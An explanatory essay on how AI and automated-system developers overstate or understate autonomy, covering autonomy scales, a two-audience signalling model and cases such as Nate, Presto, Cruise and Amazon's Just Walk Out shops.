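# Why developers overstate or understate the autonomy of their AI systems

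## What a claim of autonomy says and what it leaves out

A machine's autonomy is the extent to which it completes a stated task in a stated environment without human decisions or help. Developers apply the word to cars, weapons and, more recently, AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. Buyers, regulators and courts act on these descriptions, which can be wrong in two ways. A developer overstates a system's autonomy by saying it needs less human involvement than it does, and understates it by saying it needs more. Developers have reason to overstate autonomy when they want prestige and sales, and to understate it when rules apply only above some degree of autonomy. Liability can give them reason to do either.

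Claims of autonomy are hard to interpret partly because the word has no settled meaning. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, observed that "autonomous robot" makes one person think of a Roomba vacuum cleaner and another of the Terminator, and that the scales people use to rank autonomy rarely agree. Definitions of AI agents are also unsettled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither definition specifies how often a person has to step in, which a buyer would need to know.

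### Autonomy, capability and automation

A statement about autonomy is true or false only once the speaker has specified the system, the task, the environment and the people around it. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) give the example of a thermostat, which keeps a house warm without help until it drifts out of calibration. For that task in that place, it is about as autonomous as a machine can be, but it would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. They also note that a Navy SEAL looks highly autonomous until one considers the teammates on whom the mission depends. The Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, took much the same view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It attributed autonomy to the whole human-machine system that carries out a mission, and objected to treating it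 as a component that engineers add to a vehicle.

Capability is how well a system performs a task, whether or not people help it, and it is separate from autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and can do so without changing its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on small, well-defined jobs. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the power to act on an intention, which depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but does sums all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

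Bradshaw and colleagues find that "autonomy" has two meanings, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because engineers who feared an expensive failure micromanaged machines that could have done more alone. Someone could accurately call such a rover autonomous because of what it was able to do, or human-controlled because of what NASA let it do.

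Automation is a looser idea than either. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, uses the word in its dictionary sense of using machines to replace human labour. A car that steers and holds its speed while a driver watches the road automates much of the driving, but it cannot finish the trip without the driver. Automation can even create work, because operators take on extra monitoring when a machine takes over part of the job, as Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*.

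That extra work is easy to leave out of a description. It consists of interventions, which are human acts during a task that approve, correct, guide or replace what the system does. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per task, hour, mile or decision. It is closer to a direct measure of autonomy than any label, though it has its own measurement problems.

### The scales in use

Discussions of weapons usually describe autonomy in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts and nobody is in a position to stop it in time. These terms suit single actions, but people often apply them to whole machines. A drone can navigate with the human out of the loop but still need a person's approval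 before it fires.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the choice of action, the paper uses a ten-point scale that grew out of Sheridan's work in the 1970s. At point 1 the computer offers no help. At point 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, which amounts to a human in the loop, and at point 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At point 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. A missile-warning system might rate near the top for gathering and analysing information and near the bottom for choosing an action, so an honest description of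 it needs a separate rating for each of the four functions.

The best-known scale is the set of six driving levels that SAE International first issued in 2014. SAE defines the levels by which jobs the driver does and which the system does. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to what happens on the road. A further job, which SAE calls the fallback, is taking over when something fails or when the car leaves its operating domain, the conditions (road type, weather, place, speed) in which the feature is designed to work.

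| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must stay ready | Limited |
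| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typically skilled person could drive |

The steps between the upper levels represent different kinds of change. Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. Between Levels 3 and 4, the system also takes over the fallback, so a Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, for instance on the hard shoulder, even if its passenger is asleep. Between Levels 4 and 5, the division of work stays the same and only the operating domain grows. SAE International concedes that the taxonomy combines two separate axes, the human role and the driving conditions, into one set of numbers for simplicity.

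Feng and colleagues base their scale for AI agents on the role left to the user. They illustrate each role with the same agent, using the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on request. A *collaborator* edits a shared plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. With a *consultant*, the agent leads and asks for preferences and expert knowledge; the user can comment or pause the work but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

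Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how involved the user is, and they define the user as whoever issues the initial request. Staff whom the developer employs to rescue the agent when it gets stuck are therefore not users. This gap matters for checking developers' accounts because, on a literal reading, a product could count as highly autonomous when its customer only observes, even if the developer's staff do much of the work.

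### Why a single number misleads

An SAE level records what the maker designed a feature to do. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify one. The maker picks the level, as Tesla picked Level 2 for the system it sold as Full Self-Driving. A person asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as ready to take over, because the design gives that person the role. A prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 is already Level 4, even while a test driver supervises every mile and takes the wheel when needed. A company can therefore accurately announce that it is testing Level 4 cars on public roads, however often the test drivers intervene.

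A higher level of driving automation can be easier to achieve than a lower one. SAE International notes that shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, since nothing unexpected can get onto the track. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather is a much greater technical achievement. For this reason, SAE asks anyone describing a feature between Levels 1 and 4 to give its operating domain along with its level. SAE treats the levels as names for categories and does not consider Level 4 "better" than Level 3. But because the levels are numbered from 0 to 5, the public is likely to read them as a ranking.

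One vehicle can also have features at several levels. SAE's example is a car with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be accurate only while the valet parking is engaged. SAE recommends against the terms "autonomous vehicle" and "self-driving" partly because they describe the whole vehicle, while the level of automation depends on which feature is engaged.

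The Defense Science Board had raised a broader version of this complaint before the SAE levels existed. Its members reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and recommended that the department drop the idea. They argued that a mission consists of many functions, several running at once, and that some may need a human in the loop while the computer handles others. So a system can be at more than one level at once, and the mix changes during the mission. The board also thought that military planners had misread Sheridan. His scale described how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given time, but the armed services had turned it into a development plan in which each level was a milestone on the way to the next.

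The board considered this an expensive mistake. It said that engineers trying to reach the next level built machine functions and neglected the joint work of machine and crew, so commanders had to fill the gaps with people. The board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft, after demand for patrols exceeded what the designers had planned for. The figure does not prove that level scales caused the staffing, and the board's evidence is mostly its members' observation of military programmes. But it does show that a label such as "unmanned" can describe the cockpit accurately and still reveal little about the human labour around the vehicle.

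Bradshaw and colleagues endorsed the board's case and added further objections. Several are advice to engineers: the scales neglect teamwork, give little help in writing software, do not specifically address whether people can use and understand the machine, and have fallen behind the problems designers now face. Others bear directly on what a developer can claim. Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and physical action, as interchangeable, present simultaneous activity as a sequence, and ignore context, on which autonomy depends. Their order is also unreliable, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation. A single scale has no good place for such a machine, whose operators have given it more freedom than it can handle.

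Defenders of levels reply that a legislator who wants to regulate some cars and not others needs a line, and that the board's alternative, describing how cognitive functions are allocated between human and computer, does not supply one. SAE International wanted its levels to be usable by lawyers, journalists and the public as well as engineers, and they have been widely adopted. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted them, according to *Levels of Automation*, a page by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association. China published its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in 2026, as TechNode reported in *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a retrospective from SAE's own press, credits the taxonomy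 with giving the field a common terminology while it was still learning what it was building.

The reply is correct but limited, and the levels are less simple than their popularity suggests. The main change in 2021 was more language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). In the September 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), SAE rewrote the short descriptions of all the levels above 0 to make the differences easier to grasp. Level 2 is now described as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", which is harder to mistake for self-driving than "partial driving automation" was. SAE warns in the same passage that these plain descriptions are not the definitions, so the public and the engineers are still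 reading different texts. A scale like this is useful for showing which jobs the maker expects a person to do, but a level doesn't indicate how well the system performs or how often people rescue it.

### One coding agent, three true descriptions

An AI agent might fix faults in a company's software by reading each fault report, planning the repair and writing the code without help. It has to ask its user for permission before it deletes a file, and an engineer has to check and approve the result before anything goes live.

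The developer of a software repair system could call it an autonomous software engineer that takes a fault report and works out the repair by itself, which is true of the planning and the writing. The developer could also call it a human-in-the-loop tool that cannot delete a file without a person's approval, which is true of deletions. Or the developer could call it a drafting aid whose every output a qualified engineer reviews before use, which is also true but makes the system sound much less capable. None of these descriptions is a lie, but each picks one function and lets the listener assume that the rest of the system works the same way.

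The scales do not determine which description is best. On Feng and colleagues' ladder, the user is an approver while the agent works, but an engineer who rewrites half the code afterwards looks more like a collaborator, if the engineer counts as a user. In loop terms, the human is out of the loop for planning but in it for deletion and release.

Counting interventions helps only after someone decides where the task ends. Suppose the agent handles 200 faults in a month. In 10 of them it asks once for permission to delete a file, and a person reviews every repair before it goes live. If the task ends when the agent hands over its code, the intervention rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 0.05 per task. If the task ends when the repair goes live, the 200 reviews count too, and the rate is 210 ÷ 200, or 1.05 per task, which is 21 times as high.

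Even when people agree on how many times a human intervened, the count doesn't show how carefully that person reviewed the work. An engineer who reads every line and one who clicks "approve" after two seconds each add one intervention to the log. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping at the approver level. They conclude that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none, even though the two would be assigned different levels of autonomy.

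To describe the coding agent completely, its developer would have to state five facts:

1. The task, with its beginning and end. "Writes a repair" and "delivers a repair that is safe to release" are different claims.
2. The environment, which here means the programming languages, the codebases and the permissions the agent has. A record earned on small, tidy projects tells a bank little about its forty-year-old payment system.
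3. Who can intervene, and by what means. The list has to include the developer's own staff as well as the customer's.
4. How often those people do intervene, in a stated unit, with a note of which acts count.
5. Who answers for the result. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that only people are held responsible for consequences, so the answer has to be a person or an organisation. An SAE level does not supply it, because SAE International limits the roles in its tables to the technical side of operating the vehicle and leaves the legal side out.

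## Why one developer gives different audiences different accounts

The coding agent's developer could choose among the three true descriptions to suit the audience, describing the agent to customers as an autonomous engineer and to a regulator as a human-in-the-loop tool. This isn't necessarily dishonest. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the law should not treat disclosure as all or nothing, because the people a system judges, the wider public and commercial rivals use information about it for different purposes. They also warn that companies can claim trade secrecy to hide choices that serve only themselves. Accounts that differ in detail are therefore normal, but they mislead when they contradict each other or when each gives its listener a false idea of how much work people do.

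### What each audience rewards

Buyers will pay more for a machine that needs less of their attention. Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with machines, coined a term for the resulting exaggeration in a 2020 journal article, "Autonowashing: The Greenwashing of Vehicle Automation". *Regulators Are Finally Starting to Tackle Autonowashing* (Abuelsamid, 2020) quotes her full definition, which covers "unverified or misleading claims" that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly autonomous product requires. In a passage reprinted by Gizmodo Australia, Dixon attributes the practice to short-term profit. Customers form their idea of a car from exaggerated marketing long before they first drive it, and those who overestimate its autonomy are more likely to trust it too much and crash. One of Dixon's examples is Mercedes-Benz, which in 2016 advertised an E-Class as a car that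 could drive itself. Mercedes fought the complaints at first and then withdrew the campaign, according to TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020).

Investors also reward strong claims about AI, at least for a while. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what managers at 721 US companies said about AI on earnings calls with the number of AI specialists on their staff, according to employees' résumés. Companies whose managers talked more about AI did not hire more AI staff over the next two years. In a later summary, Li reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk raised a company's share return by 0.2% over three days, but that within a year the gain had reversed to a loss of 1.9%. Managers talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of a share offering, when the market rewarded the talk about seven times as strongly.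 Li left out technology companies and studied claims about investing in AI, so the results apply to claims of autonomy only by analogy, but they show how a manager can profit from a claim that investors later mark down.

There is less evidence about recruits. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) cites research in which companies facing strong technological competition published more about the skills they wanted, to attract engineers. Attracting engineers is a reason to look advanced, but the finding doesn't show that anyone exaggerated.

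Courts and regulators can hold the same high claim against developers, which gives them a reason to understate. Understatement has no settled name. Ju uses "AI hushing" for companies that disclose less AI investment than they have made, but those companies do so to keep secrets from rivals. "Human-washing" already refers to AI that pretends to be a person, as GZERO Media's *What is “human-washing”?* explains. Read literally, Dixon's definition would cover a developer who exaggerates the need for supervision, though the examples all concern developers who play it down.

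A false claim can hurt the speaker only if someone can check it. Investors in General Motors sued over statements about its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, whose executives had said that its cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) report in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that in March 2025 the judge let the investors sue over "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless". Reasonable investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, whereas SAE's definition of Level 4 gave the court something to compare the cars with.

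Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, conclude that companies are safer using plain, nontechnical language in public. That is sensible advice for a client, but it means that the threat of a lawsuit discourages precise claims more than vague ones. Vague language does not always protect a company, though. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, describes a case in which the court allowed claims over the phrase "out of the loop" to proceed, reading it to mean that the vehicles ran without any human input. Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026) warns that companies deploying AI agents may also be liable if they fail to disclose how much human oversight the agents require.

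### One speaker and two listeners

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, the economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when listeners should believe a speaker with such mixed incentives. "Cheap talk" means claims that are free to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified. In their model, the speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, but the two listeners do not. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what the speaker gets from each listener's choice.

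Let *v*₁ be what the speaker gains in state 1 if the first listener takes the action that fits state 1 instead of the other action, and let *v*₂ be the corresponding gain in state 2. If the two talk in private, the listener can believe the speaker only when *v*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ ≥ 0. Otherwise the speaker would rather lie in at least one state, and a sensible listener ignores the message. The same rule applies to the second listener, with gains *w*₁ and *w*₂. If both listeners hear one public message, only the speaker's total gain in each state matters, so the message is believable when *v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0. A speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will therefore be honest in public, but the reverse is not always true.

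Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. In private, it would always tell the rating agency that profits were high and the union that they were low, so neither should believe it. In public, a claim that helps the firm with one listener hurts it with the other, so its statement may become credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. In *one-sided discipline*, the speaker would be honest with one listener even in private, and that relationship matters enough that the speaker is honest with both in public.

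A second audience can also destroy trust, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. A referee may write a frank letter about a job candidate in confidence but a bland one if the candidate will read it. Similarly, a developer might tell a safety regulator frankly how often its staff rescue a system, but stop doing so if customers could read the figures. This is an argument for keeping some reports confidential. According to Pao and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summaries must not be materially false or misleading.

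This invented example applies the model to autonomy. Suppose a developer gains 10 if buyers believe its system is highly autonomous, but faces duties that cost it 8 if a regulator believes the system is above a threshold of autonomy. The expected penalty is 4 for overstating autonomy and 3 for understating it. System A is actually below the threshold, and System B is above it.

| System | Honest account to everyone | One false public statement | High claim to buyers, low claim to regulator |
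|---|---|---|---|
| A, truly below the threshold | 0 | 10 − 4 − 8 = −2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B, truly above the threshold | 10 − 8 = 2 | −3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Suppose system A has little autonomy and system B has a lot. If A's developer publicly overstates the system's autonomy, it wins buyers but takes on regulatory duties it did not owe. B's developer can avoid those duties by publicly understating its system's autonomy, but then it loses buyers. Both therefore do best by being honest, as long as everyone hears the same statement. Once they can speak to buyers and the regulator separately, A's developer does better by overstating autonomy to buyers, and B's by understating it to the regulator.

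Farrell and Gibbons's model has no penalties, but in this example A's developer is honest in public only because overstating is penalized. If the expected penalty is *p*, a public overstatement earns the developer 10 − *p* − 8, or 2 − *p*, while honesty earns 0, so overstating is more profitable when *p* is below 2. The expected penalty can fall that far without any change in the law. For example, a fine of 40 with a one-in-ten chance of detection is an expected penalty of 4. If the chance drops to one in twenty-five, the expected penalty is 1.6 and overstating earns 0.4. B's developer would be honest in public even without a penalty, because honesty earns 2 and understating would then earn 0. But if the duties cost 14, honesty would earn −4, and B's developer would prefer to understate, which earns −3.

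When a developer can give each audience a separate account, honesty is the better choice only if the expected penalty exceeds 10 for overstating and 8 for understating. If the developer must make a single public statement, the penalty for overstating only has to exceed 2 and understating needs no penalty, because each audience helps deter the developer from lying to the other.

The payoffs of 6 and 7 assume that each audience believes what it hears. Listeners in Farrell and Gibbons's model would not, because they would realise that the developer makes the same high claim to buyers whatever the truth. Separate accounts benefit the developer only if listeners are more trusting than that, and experiments suggest that they are. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov had 48 Princeton students play the game for money. Lone listeners trusted speakers more than the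 theory predicts. Adding a second listener changed speakers' behaviour as predicted in all ten comparisons, and listeners' behaviour in eight. Listeners focused mostly on their own relationship with the speaker and partly ignored the other listener, although they made this mistake less with practice. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (2013), Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues found that public talk disciplined speakers, but much less than the theory predicts.

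The speaker can also avoid committing to anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay at the firm as long as they think they have a chance, so the boss keeps both by saying nothing. A developer is in the same position if buyers already assume that its product is autonomous and regulators assume that it isn't. In the invented example, a vague public statement that left both beliefs unchanged would earn 10 for either System A or System B, more than honesty or any of the lies would earn. It would also contain no false claim to punish.

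These different accounts are rarely secret. A regulator can watch an advertisement, and anyone could compare the name Full Self-Driving with the Level 2 label in Tesla's filings. The accounts stay different because few people compare them. Pao and colleagues expect that to change as new state laws require AI companies to file more reports, which investors and regulators can compare with what the companies tell the market. They advise companies to put every statement about AI through one shared review.

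### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Contradictory accounts can also arise without any plan to deceive. Vague wording is probably the most common cause. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, studied 26,279 passages about AI in S&P 500 companies' regulatory filings. Karasan counted a passage as "operational" only if it said that the company was currently using AI, or had finished deploying it, for a stated purpose. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent but operational ones only 3.3 times, so the operational share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear language, and little was in plans or pilot projects. Karasan points out that readers cannot infer a motive from the text alone. A company may write vaguely because it has nothing definite to report, or because vagueness benefits it, as it does the boss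 with two candidates.

Sincere optimism is harder to rule out. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in March 2022 that from a technical standpoint there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue", according to the court opinion published by FindLaw. A founder can believe such a claim and be wrong. Ju describes a state between optimism and deceit, in which managers tell themselves that an inflated claim will attract the capital they need to make it true.

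People in the same company may also know different things, or use words differently. Abuelsamid notes that Nissan's chief operating officer spoke of "autonomy" when presenting ProPILOT 2.0, a system that requires the driver to watch the road. Nissan's American marketing team was more careful, calling the product ProPILOT Assist and making clear that it only assists the driver.

Finally, accounts may differ because the software has changed. If a developer updates its agent every month, an intervention rate that its engineers measured in January may be too high or too low by March. A compliance team that relies on the old figure and a sales team that relies on the new one will contradict each other in good faith. Dates and version numbers on both figures would explain the difference.

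The best evidence of deliberate misstatement is an internal figure that contradicts the public one, and proof that the speaker had seen it. US prosecutors made that comparison when they charged the founder of the shopping app Nate. They said the founder had told investors that the app was automated while knowing that its automation rate was effectively zero. Reports to regulators can serve the same purpose. After one of its cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet, Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact. Pao and colleagues report that the full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit, and that the judge in the investors' lawsuit compared it with the company's public statements. She found it plausible that Cruise and its co-founder had deliberately misled investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM’s Cruise Must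 Battle Investors’ Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025).

"Plausible" is only the standard for letting a lawsuit continue. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported that the judge released GM and several of its executives from the case in February 2026 because the disputed statements about Cruise's readiness for business were not theirs. At the end of May, the investors were still asking her to let them sue as a class, according to Kim's *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (2026).

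Without internal records, an outsider has to rely on patterns, such as the timing of claims and the direction of errors. The managers in Li's study, for example, talked up AI just before selling shares. Honest confusion should sometimes lead a developer to understate autonomy to buyers or overstate it to regulators, so errors that always favour the developer look suspicious. Even that pattern is weaker evidence than an internal figure, because sales and compliance teams that never speak to each other could produce it by each choosing the words that make their own job easier.

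## Human work behind products sold as automatic

A developer can exaggerate a system's autonomy and still deliver everything the customer paid for. A shopper who taps "buy" on a pair of trainers and receives them can't tell whether software or a person filled in the checkout form. The evidence is in the developer's staff rosters, logs and internal messages, which outsiders rarely see without a lawsuit, a leak or an official inquiry.

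### How hidden labour supports a claim

The deception can start with a demonstration. A potential investor tries the product and it works, because staff are standing by to do whatever the software can't. People handle odd cases better than immature software does, so the staged demonstration may look more polished than one run by the software alone. Some of the investor's money then pays for more staff to do the work for ordinary customers, and the developer presents the completed orders as a track record in the next round of fundraising. The developer also has to keep the automation rate (the share of tasks the software finishes alone) secret, and any employee who knows it could tell an investor.

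Customers may not mind whether a person or software completes their orders, but investors care about the automation rate because it determines what growth will cost. Suppose software costs 2 cents an order and a worker who completes an order by hand costs another $1. If the software completes a share *a* of orders alone, the average cost per order is $0.02 + $1 × (1 − *a*). At an automation rate of 95% that is 7 cents, and at zero it is $1.02. A company that earns 50 cents an order makes 43 cents in the first case and loses 52 cents in the second, where new customers increase the loss.

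### What the US government alleges about Nate

The cases against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate in 2018, contain an unusually detailed account of an alleged scheme to pass off human work as automation. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced criminal charges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, sued him. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the charges remain unproven.

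Nate promised that users could buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. Its AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger pitched the product to early investors as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere".

In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often the app currently failed, "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that Nate's target customers used most. The SEC says that people, mostly contractors in the Philippines, were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. Saniger had said that the lower figures covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that fairly represented the entire world, so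 they described hypothetical users rather than the actual ones the investor had asked about. The SEC argues that the answer still implied that most purchases needed no human help.

The same employee had tried the app, and the purchase appeared to go through as promised. The SEC alleges that Saniger required engineers to be on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. Speed mattered because Saniger had told another fund that the average order took 10 seconds, and a person needs much longer.

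The two funds each invested $4 million in the spring of 2020, and a second round that closed in June 2021 raised about $34 million. On June 11, 2021, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month. The message, if genuine, shows that Saniger had been told the internal figure.

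Few employees could have compared the company's claim with its actual automation rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office says that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the rate and told staff to keep it secret, calling the data a "trade secret". Meanwhile, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were placing orders. The SEC says that Saniger also barred the automation engineers from telling other employees about the AI's progress. Much of the company could therefore have repeated the claim in good faith.

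In the autumn of 2021, Saniger had engineers build bots, simpler programs that can complete purchases only on websites they have been set up for. He had previously dismissed such programs as "dumb bots". The SEC accepts that Nate then began to complete a significant portion of orders without manual work. From that point the alleged deception was partly about capability, because some orders were automated, but by a cruder method than investors had paid for. That part of the case resembles agent washing, the sale of ordinary software as an autonomous AI agent.

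The SEC alleges that Saniger fraudulently raised over $42 million, and prosecutors put the figure at more than $40 million. The figure of over $50 million in DealStreetAsia's *Fintech founder booked for fraud in US* is a press total for everything Nate raised, not the amount in the charges.

Nate's fundraising failed after The Information, a technology news site, questioned the company's use of AI in June 2022, and Nate closed in January 2023. Prosecutors say that even after the article, Saniger maintained that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases". He may have sincerely intended to automate the work. According to the indictment, as quoted in The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025), automation "was always the goal, it was never the reality". Prosecutors acknowledge that he acquired AI technology and hired data scientists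 to develop it. But that intention does not excuse a false answer to the investor, who had asked about the failure rate "today".

Saniger was released on a $250,000 bond and may live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In mid-2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The First Real Test* that both cases were still at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for November 5, 2026. The firm considers this the first case over AI disclosures headed for trial instead of a settlement, so it could be the first to show what prosecutors have to prove.

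### The workers Presto did not count

Presto Automation sold a system called Presto Voice, which took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. Unlike Nate, Presto was a public company, and it told investors in regulatory filings that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. In January 2025 the SEC found this claim misleading because Presto had counted only interventions by restaurant staff (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025).

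The first version built on Presto's own technology went into restaurants in September 2022. It turned customers' speech into text and displayed it to workers in countries such as the Philippines and India. The workers typed every order into the restaurant's system, and the software read a confirmation aloud to the customer. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, but workers still entered about 70% of the orders it took.

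At a restaurant using the first version with a non-intervention rate of 95%, restaurant staff step in on 5 of every 100 orders and remote workers step in on all 100. Presto counts only the staff's interventions, which gives a rate of 0.05 per order. Including the remote workers' interventions raises it to at least 1.05. The coding agent described earlier had the same two rates, but they differed because of where the task ended rather than whose help was counted. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that only certain restaurants reached 95% and that the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85%.

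Presto's measure would be reasonable for a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often the crew will have to stop other work to take an order. An investor also needs to know about the remote workers, because Presto had to pay them. The SEC found that one stock analyst who covered Presto had understood the rates to account for any human involvement.

In October 2022 one executive advised against using the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another complained that Presto was advertising high accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, since the speech recognition did transcribe the orders. Executives also called the workers "humans in the loop", although the workers entered the orders themselves rather than just approving them.

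Presto may also have repeated figures that it did not understand. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto reported completion rates of 95% to 99%, which Hi Auto had provided. The SEC found that Presto had not independently verified those rates and did not know in detail how much they depended on human work. A company that resells someone else's system can overstate its autonomy without having measured it.

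The SEC's findings carry more weight than the allegations against Saniger, but less than a verdict. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no court tested them. The SEC ordered the company to commit no further violations but imposed no fine, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation. The main provision that the SEC found Presto had violated requires only negligence, so the agency did not need to show that anyone meant to deceive.

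In November 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that workers stepped in on 70% of orders. Three months earlier it had claimed to take over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. An intervention rate depends on the staff's habits as well as the software's limits, so the 70% figure does not show that the software would have failed on that share of orders. Presto's later chief executive argued that workers stepped in too often, Restaurant Business reported in *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. The company went on to announce a version without remote workers, which would hand an order to restaurant staff only when it detected that it could not finish, according to Restaurant Dive.

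### Amazon's shops and Tesla's robots

At Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers pick up goods and leave, and cameras and sensors work out the bill. In April 2024 The Information reported that people in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's internal target of about 50. Amazon disputed what the reviews showed, saying that the workers mainly labelled video to improve the software and checked only the small minority of shopping visits in which the system could not determine with confidence what a customer had taken.

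The disagreement is partly about what counts as an intervention. A company might record a human review when a worker corrects a receipt before Amazon charges the customer, and also when a worker labels video of the sale a week later to train the next version of the software. Only the correction affects the bill. The reported figure therefore does not prove that people worked out 70% of the bills, and Amazon's reply does not establish how many they did work out. The useful number would be the share of receipts that a person decided or changed before the charge.

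A live demonstration can mislead in a similar way. In October 2024, Tesla had its Optimus humanoid robots mingle with guests and serve drinks at a product launch near Los Angeles. Bloomberg reported that the robots could walk by themselves, but that employees had helped control their interactions with guests remotely. In one guest's video, a robot said that a human was assisting it, but that answer reached only the people who asked and those who later saw the video. Chatting and pouring drinks looked more impressive than walking, and many viewers would have assumed that the robots did those things by themselves too.

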